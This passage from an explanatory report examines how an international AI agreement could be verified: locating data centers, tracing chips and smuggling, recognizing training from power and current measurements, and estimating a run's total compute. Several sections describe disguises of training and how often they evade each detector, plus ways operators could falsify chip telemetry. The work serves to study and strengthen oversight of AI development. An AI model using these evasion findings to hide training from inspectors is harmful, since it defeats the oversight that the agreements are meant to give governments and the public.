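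The problem is worse where companies and local governments publish less. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that when Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites, only three were in China, and attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to a lack of Chinese data centers. Epoch AI deliberately uses a lower size threshold outside the United States to balance its coverage, but it still has trouble finding sites under 100 megawatts, which is ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's limit. The gap suggests that an analyst looking straight at a site can recognize it if it is about 10 megawatts or larger, but that a search would not reliably find sites that small.

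Electricity records are a second way to search. A data center draws a large, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run around the clock, so a steady load of 10 megawatts doesn't identify an AI site. Getting the records also requires the local utility's cooperation, which a foreign government could not count on. The records work well alongside overhead imagery because a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw a suspicious amount of power.

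All of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is trying to, hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. They describe the question as under-investigated and highly uncertain, so the range is closer to an informed judgment than a measurement.

### Megawatts and chips

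Cooling equipment indicates how much power a site uses, but compute thresholds measure computation, and the power needed for a given amount of computation depends on the chips. Horinger's Huawei chips use 170 megawatts to provide 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 21 megawatts per 10,000. A site with these chips would therefore reach the 10-megawatt limit with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents, and should be easier to find than an equally capable site with Nvidia chips.

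More efficient chips have the opposite effect. The third building at Google's Omaha site added 111,000 H100-equivalents for 79 megawatts, or about 14,000 per 10 megawatts. Epoch AI expects two more buildings there in 2028 with the same power supply but much better chips, and projects that they would hold about 38,000 and 51,000 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in two to two and a half months, compared with 290 days for 10,000 H100s.

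So even if the detection limit stays at 10 megawatts, the amount of training possible below it could rise several times over. Better training methods would add to this by reducing the computation a given model needs. Some proposed agreements set their thresholds far below what satellites can detect. The strictest one that Koopmanschap and Barten survey would monitor any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s.

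### Comparison with a centrifuge plant

A data center on the scale of today's largest AI projects is much more conspicuous than a secret enrichment plant. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership uses figures disclosed by the cloud company CoreWeave to derive about 1,472 watts per H100, including the rest of the computing equipment. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 147 megawatts, before cooling and other overheads. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of about a kilowatt per chip would give about 100 megawatts.

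Centrifuges need little power. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. Doing that work over a year takes an average of less than 30 kilowatts. Older machines might need ten times as much, still hundreds of times less than the AI cluster. Even a commercial plant fueling about 40 large power reactors would need only around 30 megawatts.

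Someone could therefore enrich enough uranium for a bomb in a building that looks like an ordinary workshop from above and uses about as much electricity as a supermarket. But if inspectors got inside, they could pick up particles of enriched uranium with a cotton swipe. A 147-megawatt AI cluster is hard to hide, but inspectors who reach it would find the same machines that a lawful cloud company would have.

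Inspectors should therefore expect satellites to reveal more under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one, and unannounced visits to buildings to reveal less. But how easily satellites can find AI clusters depends on the clusters' size. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents draws about as much power as a small centrifuge plant and can be just as inconspicuous, and it leaves no enriched uranium behind. If dangerous models eventually need only clusters of that size, AI training would become as hard to find as enrichment and remain harder to recognize.

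### Can counting chips do the work of counting uranium?

Because small sites are so hard to find, several proposals would start with the chips instead of the buildings. The idea resembles the accounting that nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips destroyed − chips found

Chips are in one respect easier to count than plutonium in solution, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. An inspector counting 5,000 chips doesn't have to allow for material left in pipes, as one measuring plutonium solution does.

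Chip production is also concentrated in very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate could therefore register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work today, and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

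The concentration may not last, at least in China. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Huawei would still make far fewer chips than Nvidia. But tracking Huawei's chips would depend on access to Chinese factories, and pressure on companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could not secure that access.

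Tracking chips from the factory also doesn't cover those that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figures, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, could be traced to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

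The figure is probably in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing capacity, rather than physical chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents, almost the same number. The difference matters to an inspector because a newer chip can count as several H100-equivalents and an older one as a fraction of one.

Epoch AI traced the 15.7 million chips through financial data, without inspecting them. It divided the revenue that Nvidia and other companies report by estimated prices, then allocated the result to buyers. Nvidia has said that about half of its data center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Financial analysts have estimated each customer's share, and Epoch AI checked those shares against the customers' total spending. This is a reasonable way to study an industry, but as a form of inspection it would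 be like estimating a country's plutonium from the sales accounts of its reactor builders.

Errors in such a ledger can be large compared with what an inspector is looking for. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it hadn't subtracted them from the category for other owners. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, this inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Companies' own records would be much better than these public estimates, but an inspectorate would first need the right to see them.

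Delays create further gaps between the number of chips sold and the number installed. Chips can take weeks or months after a sale to start running in a data center, while they sit with server makers or wait for power. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave alone held about 79,000 processors awaiting installation at the end of 2025. When fewer chips are installed than were sold, the rest may therefore just be in storage.

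### Smuggled and older chips

Smuggling explains some shortfalls. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of them. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. ChinaTalk puts that total somewhat higher, at 2.8 million with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but its figure includes foreign capacity that Chinese companies use over the internet.

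Two of the cases show how chip accounting might work. US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China. Epoch AI reports an allegation that data centers run by the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed contained tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had ordered. That allegation rests on a comparison of purchases with the chips on site, much as UNSCOM compared Iraq's imports of growth medium with what its hospitals used. The comparison suggests that chips went missing but does not show where they went.

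Smuggling also makes it harder to tell why a cluster was hidden. A Chinese company might leave smuggled chips off an inventory because declaring them would expose its suppliers to prosecution, even if it had never trained a large model. Finding such a cluster would prove that the inventory was false, but it would be weaker evidence of forbidden training, because smuggling alone is reason enough to hide the chips.

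Ownership records also have gaps for older chips. Epoch AI's records begin in 2022 and leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave has retired many of the 17,000 processors it owned in 2022, but somebody else may still be using them. The combined capacity of older chips is probably small compared with recent production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024, so old chips make up a shrinking share of the total. They matter more if the threshold is low.

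Several gaps would narrow if governments required owners to declare their chips when an agreement began. Inspectors could then compare sales records with the declarations and look for hidden sites mainly in countries where the two did not match. Baker and colleagues say suppliers of other specialized data center equipment could also provide records. If someone left chips out of a declaration, purchases of cooling units and transformers for the same building might still reveal the site.

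### What a located chip proves

Even a complete inventory of AI chips would establish less than an inventory of nuclear material, because AI chips, unlike uranium enriched to 60 percent, have many civilian uses. Most owners use their chips for several of these purposes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and outside cloud customers. The split is very uncertain, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates DeepMind's share at the end of 2025 at between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent most of them from cloud companies.

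Researchers have also known less about where the chips are than about who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier Epoch AI count that located sites holding only 15 percent of world capacity. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI, a small research group working mostly from public sources, estimated that it covered 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Its database now includes 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing power, where, it says, companies may experiment on, train or deploy models.

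An agreement could make the location of chips matter more by requiring owners to register them, much as states must declare nuclear material. Inspectors who found 20,000 unregistered chips could then report a violation the same day, without knowing what the chips had been computing. They would still need to find that out for registered chips.

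## Can training be recognized from measurements of the machines?

The same chips do both lawful and forbidden work, but measurements can give some evidence of what registered chips are computing. Experiments published in 2026 show that training draws electricity in a pattern that inference mostly lacks, and that instruments can often detect this pattern. These experiments are the strongest evidence against the claim that AI training has no signature.

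### Where the pattern comes from

In each training step, the chip runs the model on some data (the forward pass), works out how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and then updates the weights. Inference needs only forward passes.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it. A developer can spread that energy use over time but can't avoid it. Total energy use alone doesn't reveal training, though, because a chip could use as much energy by running the model on three times as much text.

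Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update makes training stand out more than anything else. The chip spends most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory rather than calculating, so its power draw briefly drops.

Large training runs add a second pattern. Developers split the data for each step among thousands of chips, which must combine their results before the next step can begin, so the chips start and stop calculating together. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power use of data centers, reports that a large cluster's power use can drop by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second, and that this happens every few seconds as a training step ends.

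Machines running inference don't share a regular rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) measured repeated drops in power during training and irregular bursts during inference. In *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) explain that in ordinary data centers the fluctuations of many independent tasks tend to average out.

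The contrast grows with the size of the cluster. The variation in total power grows roughly in proportion to √*N* if *N* chips vary independently, and in proportion to *N* if they vary together. For 10,000 chips that each vary by 100 watts, the total would vary by about 10 kilowatts in the first case and 1 megawatt in the second.

### The rhythm on the power grid

A utility has already recorded this rhythm by accident. In July 2025, engineers at Dominion Energy in Virginia noticed swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a transmission line, shortly after another line nearby had gone out of service. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced the swings to a 100-megawatt data center whose load rose and fell every 2.5 seconds. The rhythm had started before the outage, which only pushed it onto a single line, though at first the outage seemed to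 have made the grid unstable. A later paper, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), describes the site as an AI training load.

The rhythm changed over about a year of records. It was 0.7 cycles a second in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 nearly a year later, but the most common value was 0.2. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The later paper attributes such changes to operators adjusting how they schedule and divide the work.

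These records show that the rhythm can pass through a building's power equipment and reach the utility, but neither paper tested whether an observer could reliably tell training from other work. The rhythm faded quickly with distance. At the next large substation it spread across several lines and transformers, and the generators at the nearest power plant showed no noticeable response. A foreign government can detect the shock waves from a nuclear test from abroad, but to detect this rhythm it would need measurements from the local network.

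Field records like this are scarce. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reviewed 160 documents on how data centers behave as electrical loads and found that almost all simulations of these swings use artificial power profiles or profiles derived from computer activity logs. The companies that run large sites mostly keep their real measurements private.

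### Readings from the chip's own software

Nvidia's chips constantly measure their own condition. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. None of the nine measurements exposes the model or its data, which would ease Daley's worry that monitoring would reveal secrets.

The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200. The runs covered training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then built a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to separate training from everything else.

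The program was right 98.2 percent of the time on runs it had not seen. It recognized 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. It also scored above 99 percent on each type of chip when it had learned only from the other eight.

A ratio of 32 is better than the glaucoma scan's, but each judgment covered only 30 seconds. If the errors were random, a chip doing lawful work would cause a false alarm about every 16 minutes. More likely, the errors cluster in kinds of lawful work that resemble training. In that case, watching longer would not clear an innocent operator, because the same work would keep setting off the alarm.

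Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training and improving the detector in response. The detector caught a disguise every time once it had learned from examples of it, and 92.2 percent of the time on average when the disguise was not among those examples. The hardest of these unfamiliar disguises were designed by someone who knew how the detector worked, and it caught 43 to 87 percent of them. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips at once. This is encouraging for inspectors because large training runs need many chips, though the tests used no more than eight.

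The method's readings come from software the operator controls, so the operator could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say a monitoring system would need chips with tamper-resistant readings, a secure channel to the inspectors and protected monitoring software. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), tamper-resistant readings and verified monitoring software do not exist yet.

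For now, the method would be more useful to a cloud company checking its customers than to foreign inspectors checking the cloud company. Customers who rent chips usually can't alter the readings the owner gets from the hardware. Under Daley's agreement, an honest provider could use these readings to detect a customer who was training in secret.

### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem of falsified readings by clamping a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. The coil senses the current's magnetic field, so the operator's software cannot change the reading without changing what the chip does.

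The researchers measured the current 10 million times a second in five-second recordings. For each of 17 published language models, they made 10 recordings of inference and 30 of training. They added 250 recordings of an idle chip and of non-AI work such as sorting, for a total of 930. A random forest classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

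The method may work with a slower instrument. Almost all of the signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95 percent when the researchers reduced the sampling rate 256-fold.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained on the other three. It detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time, and the hardest one 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the weight update raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98 percent. But they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so it might not work as well against a new one.

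The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the effect on speed, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

All of these recordings came from one chip, and the inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later tried two versions of the detector on new recordings from an H200. The version that had learned from disguised training wrongly flagged every recording of lawful prompt reading. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4 percent, but it completely missed one disguised training run. Kimpson used a much smaller model and a different measuring setup, which may explain much of the failure, but inspectors would also encounter models and equipment different from those in the original experiment.

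### One meter for a whole building

Inspectors are unlikely to be able to attach a probe to every chip in a hall of 100,000. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) suggests that a meter on the power supply to a rack or a whole building is more realistic. The meter would take about 10 readings a second, a million times fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. They took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). In the simulation, power drops by about 30 percent while the chips exchange results, and the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. They wrote their own model of inference, in which power fluctuates a lot but has no regular cycle. In each simulated building, one main job accounted for 90 percent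 of the computing load's peak power, and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the main job as training or inference.

The rhythm of a real run drifts, because one overheated chip or a congested network slows every step. The detector therefore has to follow it. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and measures the strength of 23 frequencies in each frame. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to make this score as high as possible:

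score = (total strength of the chosen frequencies − total size of the jumps between frames) ÷ number of frames

Strength here means how far a frequency is above the typical level in its frame, on a logarithmic scale. Each frequency step in a jump subtracts one point from a path's score. Training produces a strong line whose frequency changes slowly, so a smooth path along it scores well. A path through the scattered peaks that inference produces loses too many points in jumps.

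The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1 percent of five-minute periods of inference would exceed it. The detector then caught every training run with little or moderate drift in its rhythm, and 96 percent of runs with large drift. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 96, close to the maximum of 100 for this false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of runs with no drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift.

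The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 percent, because the high and low parts of a cycle largely cancel out. An ordinary electricity meter that records a total every 15 minutes would show no rhythm.

### A day of watching

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a lawful site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the periods into a running test, which raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of lawful work.

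The detector was also tested against eight disguises at various strengths. In 43 of the 46 cases, it recognized training in at least 95 percent of five-minute periods. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the periods, but the running test detected 87 percent of those runs within a day.

An alarm from the running test is strong evidence of hidden training. Dividing the detection rate of 87 percent by the observed false-alarm rate of 0.15 percent gives a likelihood ratio of 580. Because there were only three false alarms, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 1,700. A day without an alarm is much weaker evidence that no training is hidden. Assuming an operator hiding training would use the best disguise, a day without an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 0.13, which reduces the odds of hidden training by a factor of about eight. Watching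 for longer would not help much, because in 25 of the 26 simulated runs that escaped detection, the evidence did not build up over time.

The best disguise made the model learn less from the same amount of computation, though the chips ran just as fast. In a small experiment, a developer needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, or 81 percent more after careful tuning. Another strong disguise required 267 percent more. With 93 percent more computation, a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would take about 56 days, giving inspectors almost four more weeks to find other evidence. But the experiment used a model with 30 million parameters (weights), far smaller than commercial models, and the extra computation needed may be different at full scale.

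### Other sources of the same rhythm

The meter detects a steady rhythm, which some lawful work also has. Kimpson and colleagues list several examples, including servers that only read prompts under constant demand, AI models that work through large batches of stored questions, and non-AI programs that repeat a similar cycle.

The hardware can also cause rhythmic fluctuations. In one A100 chip that was measured, the power controls caused fluctuations at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second. These should matter less at a large site, since the controls on different chips are not synchronized.

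The simulated inference was designed to have no steady rhythm, so the 1 percent false-alarm rate does not account for lawful work that has one. If one lawful site in ten regularly ran work with a rhythm like that of training, and the detector flagged all of those sites, the false-alarm rate would be at least 10 percent and the likelihood ratio could not exceed 10. Inspectors could list the known lawful rhythms at each site, but they would need access to the site to do so.

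Real training may also differ from the simulation. The most common rhythm at the Dominion site was 0.2 cycles a second, below the detector's range of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. Inspectors could extend the range downward, but they would need to use longer frames.

Operators also have lawful reasons to smooth their power use, which can make training harder to recognize. Large swings can disturb the grid, and *EasyRider* proposes equipment to reduce them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the US utility Southern Company limits such swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. A meter on the grid side of smoothing equipment might detect only a faint rhythm or none. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate complete smoothing. They suggest putting the meter between the equipment and the chips, but inspectors would then need access to the inside of the site.

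They plan to repeat the study with an external meter and real training on many chips, but do not yet have the hardware. Until someone runs that study, their detection rates are predictions.

### Checking against permitted work

The three methods so far all start from what training looks like, so an unforeseen disguise might defeat them. Kimpson's November study instead modeled only permitted work and flagged anything that departed from it. The IAEA did something similar in North Korea when it checked whether the plutonium matched the operator's account.

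Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work, which was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. It was an isolation forest, which splits data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each item from the rest. Unusual items need fewer splits. The detector scored the current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked too unusual.

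The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways, although it was given no examples of training, disguised or not. On the test day it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, some only about five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The half hour of inference caused no false alarms, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of six an hour. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would be too many if each chip had its own monitor, because a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour.

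The method depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all prompt reading. Inspectors would notice that mistake. Including training in the recordings, by accident or on purpose, would be worse, because the detector could then miss hidden training without raising false alarms. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the detector with known training.

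Keeping the recordings up to date could be laborious. When Kimpson used a short recording from one day as the only reference, the detector wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. A company that served many models would also have to declare and record every kind of work it did. The experiment used one chip and one 168-million-parameter model, and did not include the disguise that caused the most trouble in the two earlier hardware studies.

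An alarm from this detector means that the work was undeclared, but not necessarily that it was training. The detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time while the chip was doing undeclared non-AI work, so an alarm does little to distinguish training from other undeclared work (the likelihood ratio is about 1).

### The four studies compared

| Study | What it measured | Undisguised training | Disguised training | Cost of disguise | Main limits |
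|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings; 1,404 runs on 9 types of chip | 98.9% caught, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% caught for the hardest unseen disguises | — | Operator could falsify the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200; 930 recordings | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught for the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an extra rule | Training 28–69% slower | One chip; inference only read prompts |
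| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole building | At least 96% caught, 1% false alarms per five minutes | At least 87% caught over a day, about 0.1% false alarms | 93–267% more computation for the strongest disguises | No real site; other loads share the rhythm |
| Kimpson | Current to one H200; 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of windows flagged | All 188 hidden episodes caught | — | One small model; alarm means only "undeclared" |

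The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different disguises and counted different things, from five-second windows to whole days. Instruments closer to the chip generally gave more detailed evidence but would be harder to install across a large site. The building meter would be the easiest to install and is the only one of the four methods whose results come entirely from simulation.

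The methods might work better in combination. If an operator falsified the chips' own power readings, the total might no longer agree with an outside meter. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison on a small scale, checking a desktop computer's readings against a plug-in power meter for 49 types of work. But two detectors that rely on power draw are not independent, because the same unusual but lawful job could cause errors in both.

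Every one of these methods also requires a known machine that inspectors can reach, or at least one whose readings they can trust. None would help with a small hidden site that satellites had missed. Power draw is also a poor guide to how much computation took place. With nothing but a power meter, inspectors could in the worst case fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's entire declared capacity, according to the calculations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

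## Does recognizing training show that a rule was broken?

Most of the training that a power meter detected would be lawful, since Daley's agreement restricts only the largest runs. Suppose inspectors metered 200 data centers, of which 100 were training lawfully and one was doing a forbidden run. A perfect training detector would flag 101 sites, and each would have just under a 1 percent chance of being the violator. A better instrument would not help, because forbidden and permitted training would still be about equally likely to trigger it.

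A forbidden run may differ from a permitted one only in its total computation, its data or the abilities of the finished model. Baker and colleagues consider many possible rules, including limits on military AI and a duty to test whether a new model would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. A chip does much the same arithmetic on medical records as on weapons data, so inspectors could learn almost nothing from its power draw about whether either rule was followed. They would have to identify the model, data and code used in the run and then test them.

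Fine-tuning is lawful but can resemble full training. A company might train an existing model a little further so that it can answer questions about the company's products. In the data center Kimpson and colleagues simulated, power rose and fell 0.3 to 0.7 times a second during fine-tuning and 0.5 to 1.5 times a second during full training, so a rate of 0.6 could be either. The simulated power drops are much deeper in fine-tuning, which might help distinguish the two. But a meter on a whole building also records a deeper drop when more chips take part, so depth alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

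### Training that is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say which computation counts as training, because each cycle begins with inference, when the model generates the answers it will learn from.

In reinforcement learning, generating answers often takes longer than learning from them. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generation took 49 percent of each cycle for a model with 32 billion weights, or 58 percent when the answers were longer. *BatchGen* (2026) puts the share at 60 to 80 percent. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 81 percent for one model and 87 percent for another in the main reinforcement stage of a small project to train Cantonese models. That stage used 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for the project's other training stages combined. The project started from existing models, so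 these totals exclude the computation originally used to train them.

A meter's reading would depend on how the developer arranges generation and learning. If the same chips take turns at the two jobs, the power trace alternates between two patterns. According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of generation for a 32-billion-weight model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, so a five-minute reading could fall entirely inside it and correctly indicate inference. *CTRL* (2026) describes a system that does both jobs on every chip at once, so a probe would record a mixture of the two patterns.

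*ReFlow* (2026) describes a third, increasingly common arrangement, in which some machines generate answers while others train on them in parallel. This is probably the most awkward arrangement for inspectors, because an operator could put the generating machines in another building, where every measurement would correctly indicate inference. The signs that those machines belonged to a training run would be the new weights arriving at regular intervals and the answers going out.

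US export controls had a similar problem. In 2025 IFP, an American think tank, argued that the controls were written when inference mattered little to developing leading models. They mostly exempted Nvidia's H20, a chip that is poor at conventional training but 20 percent faster at inference than the restricted H100. Chinese companies could use it to generate training data and do reinforcement learning.

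Even a company with full access to its own records may find it hard to say which of its computing counts as training. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how much of their computing goes into making models more capable, but concede that this category is hard to define precisely. They class the generation step of reinforcement learning as internal inference, and list separately any customer traffic that a company later uses for training. Whether a chatbot's answer counts toward training can therefore depend on whether the company trains on it weeks later, which no measurement at the time could reveal.

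### Estimating a run's total

A rule based on total computation requires inspectors to estimate

total operations = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

where utilization is the share of the chip's maximum speed that the run actually achieves. For the speed, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for each H100. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

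If 20,000 H100s train a model for 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization, they perform 8.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Changing just one of these assumptions gives a very different answer.

| Assumption changed | Total operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| Utilization is 50 percent | 1.03 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
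| The run uses 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
| Half the time goes to generating answers, at a tenth of the speed | 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |

An inspector can count the chips and look up their speed. Old power records may show when the run began and ended. But utilization and number format depend on the software. An inspector who knew only that utilization was between 30 and 50 percent could not tell whether this run had crossed the threshold.

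The last row of the table is realistic for reinforcement learning. Chips generate text slowly because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory, as *SortedRL* explains. Learning from a piece of text takes about three times as much calculation as running the model on it, so if a developer trains once on each answer, generation is about a quarter of the calculation. But in the smaller Cantonese model, generation took 81 percent of the time. By that reckoning, the chips calculated about 13 times faster while learning than while generating, so an inspector who assumed a constant speed would get the total amount of calculation badly wrong.

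Outsiders have made errors of this size about real models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. One such estimate came from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong and had guessed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for the Claude Opus 4 models.

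Nesov revised his assumptions in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion page on the forum. He had originally assumed 8-bit numbers, where 16-bit now seemed likelier, and about twice as much training text per weight as in his revised estimate. He had also worked partly from what the models seemed to cost to run, using a utilization of 60 to 70 percent where 40 percent now fitted better. His new figures, which are also guesses, halve the hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

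Inspectors would also have to decide where one run ends and the next begins. A developer can stop training, keep the weights and resume months later on other chips. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic have extended older models this way. Two runs of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would each stay under the threshold, even though the final model would have received 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A careful rule would add the runs together, but inspectors would need the history of both to apply it.

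### What the total says about ability

Even if the inspectors established the total, they would still know fairly little about what the model could do. Some of the Claude models that Kaplan described as using fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations advanced the state of the art. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that publishing this hurt the company competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The disclosure also strengthens the case for a lower legal threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. A company would have little reason to invent such a figure, though the claim covers only "most" of its models, so the largest may have used more.

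State AI laws in California and New York use the same threshold, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In that account, Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, data generation and reinforcement learning. A limit on each run would leave most of that experimental work uncounted.

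Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10,000 H100s about 290 days to train this year, an equally capable model would take the same chips 48 days next year and 8 days the year after. A fixed computation threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models each year.

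Much of the improvement may come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published designs and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their runs were ten million times smaller than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions, so the balance may differ at full scale. But if data matter even roughly this much, two runs with identical chips, power draw and duration could produce models of very different ability.

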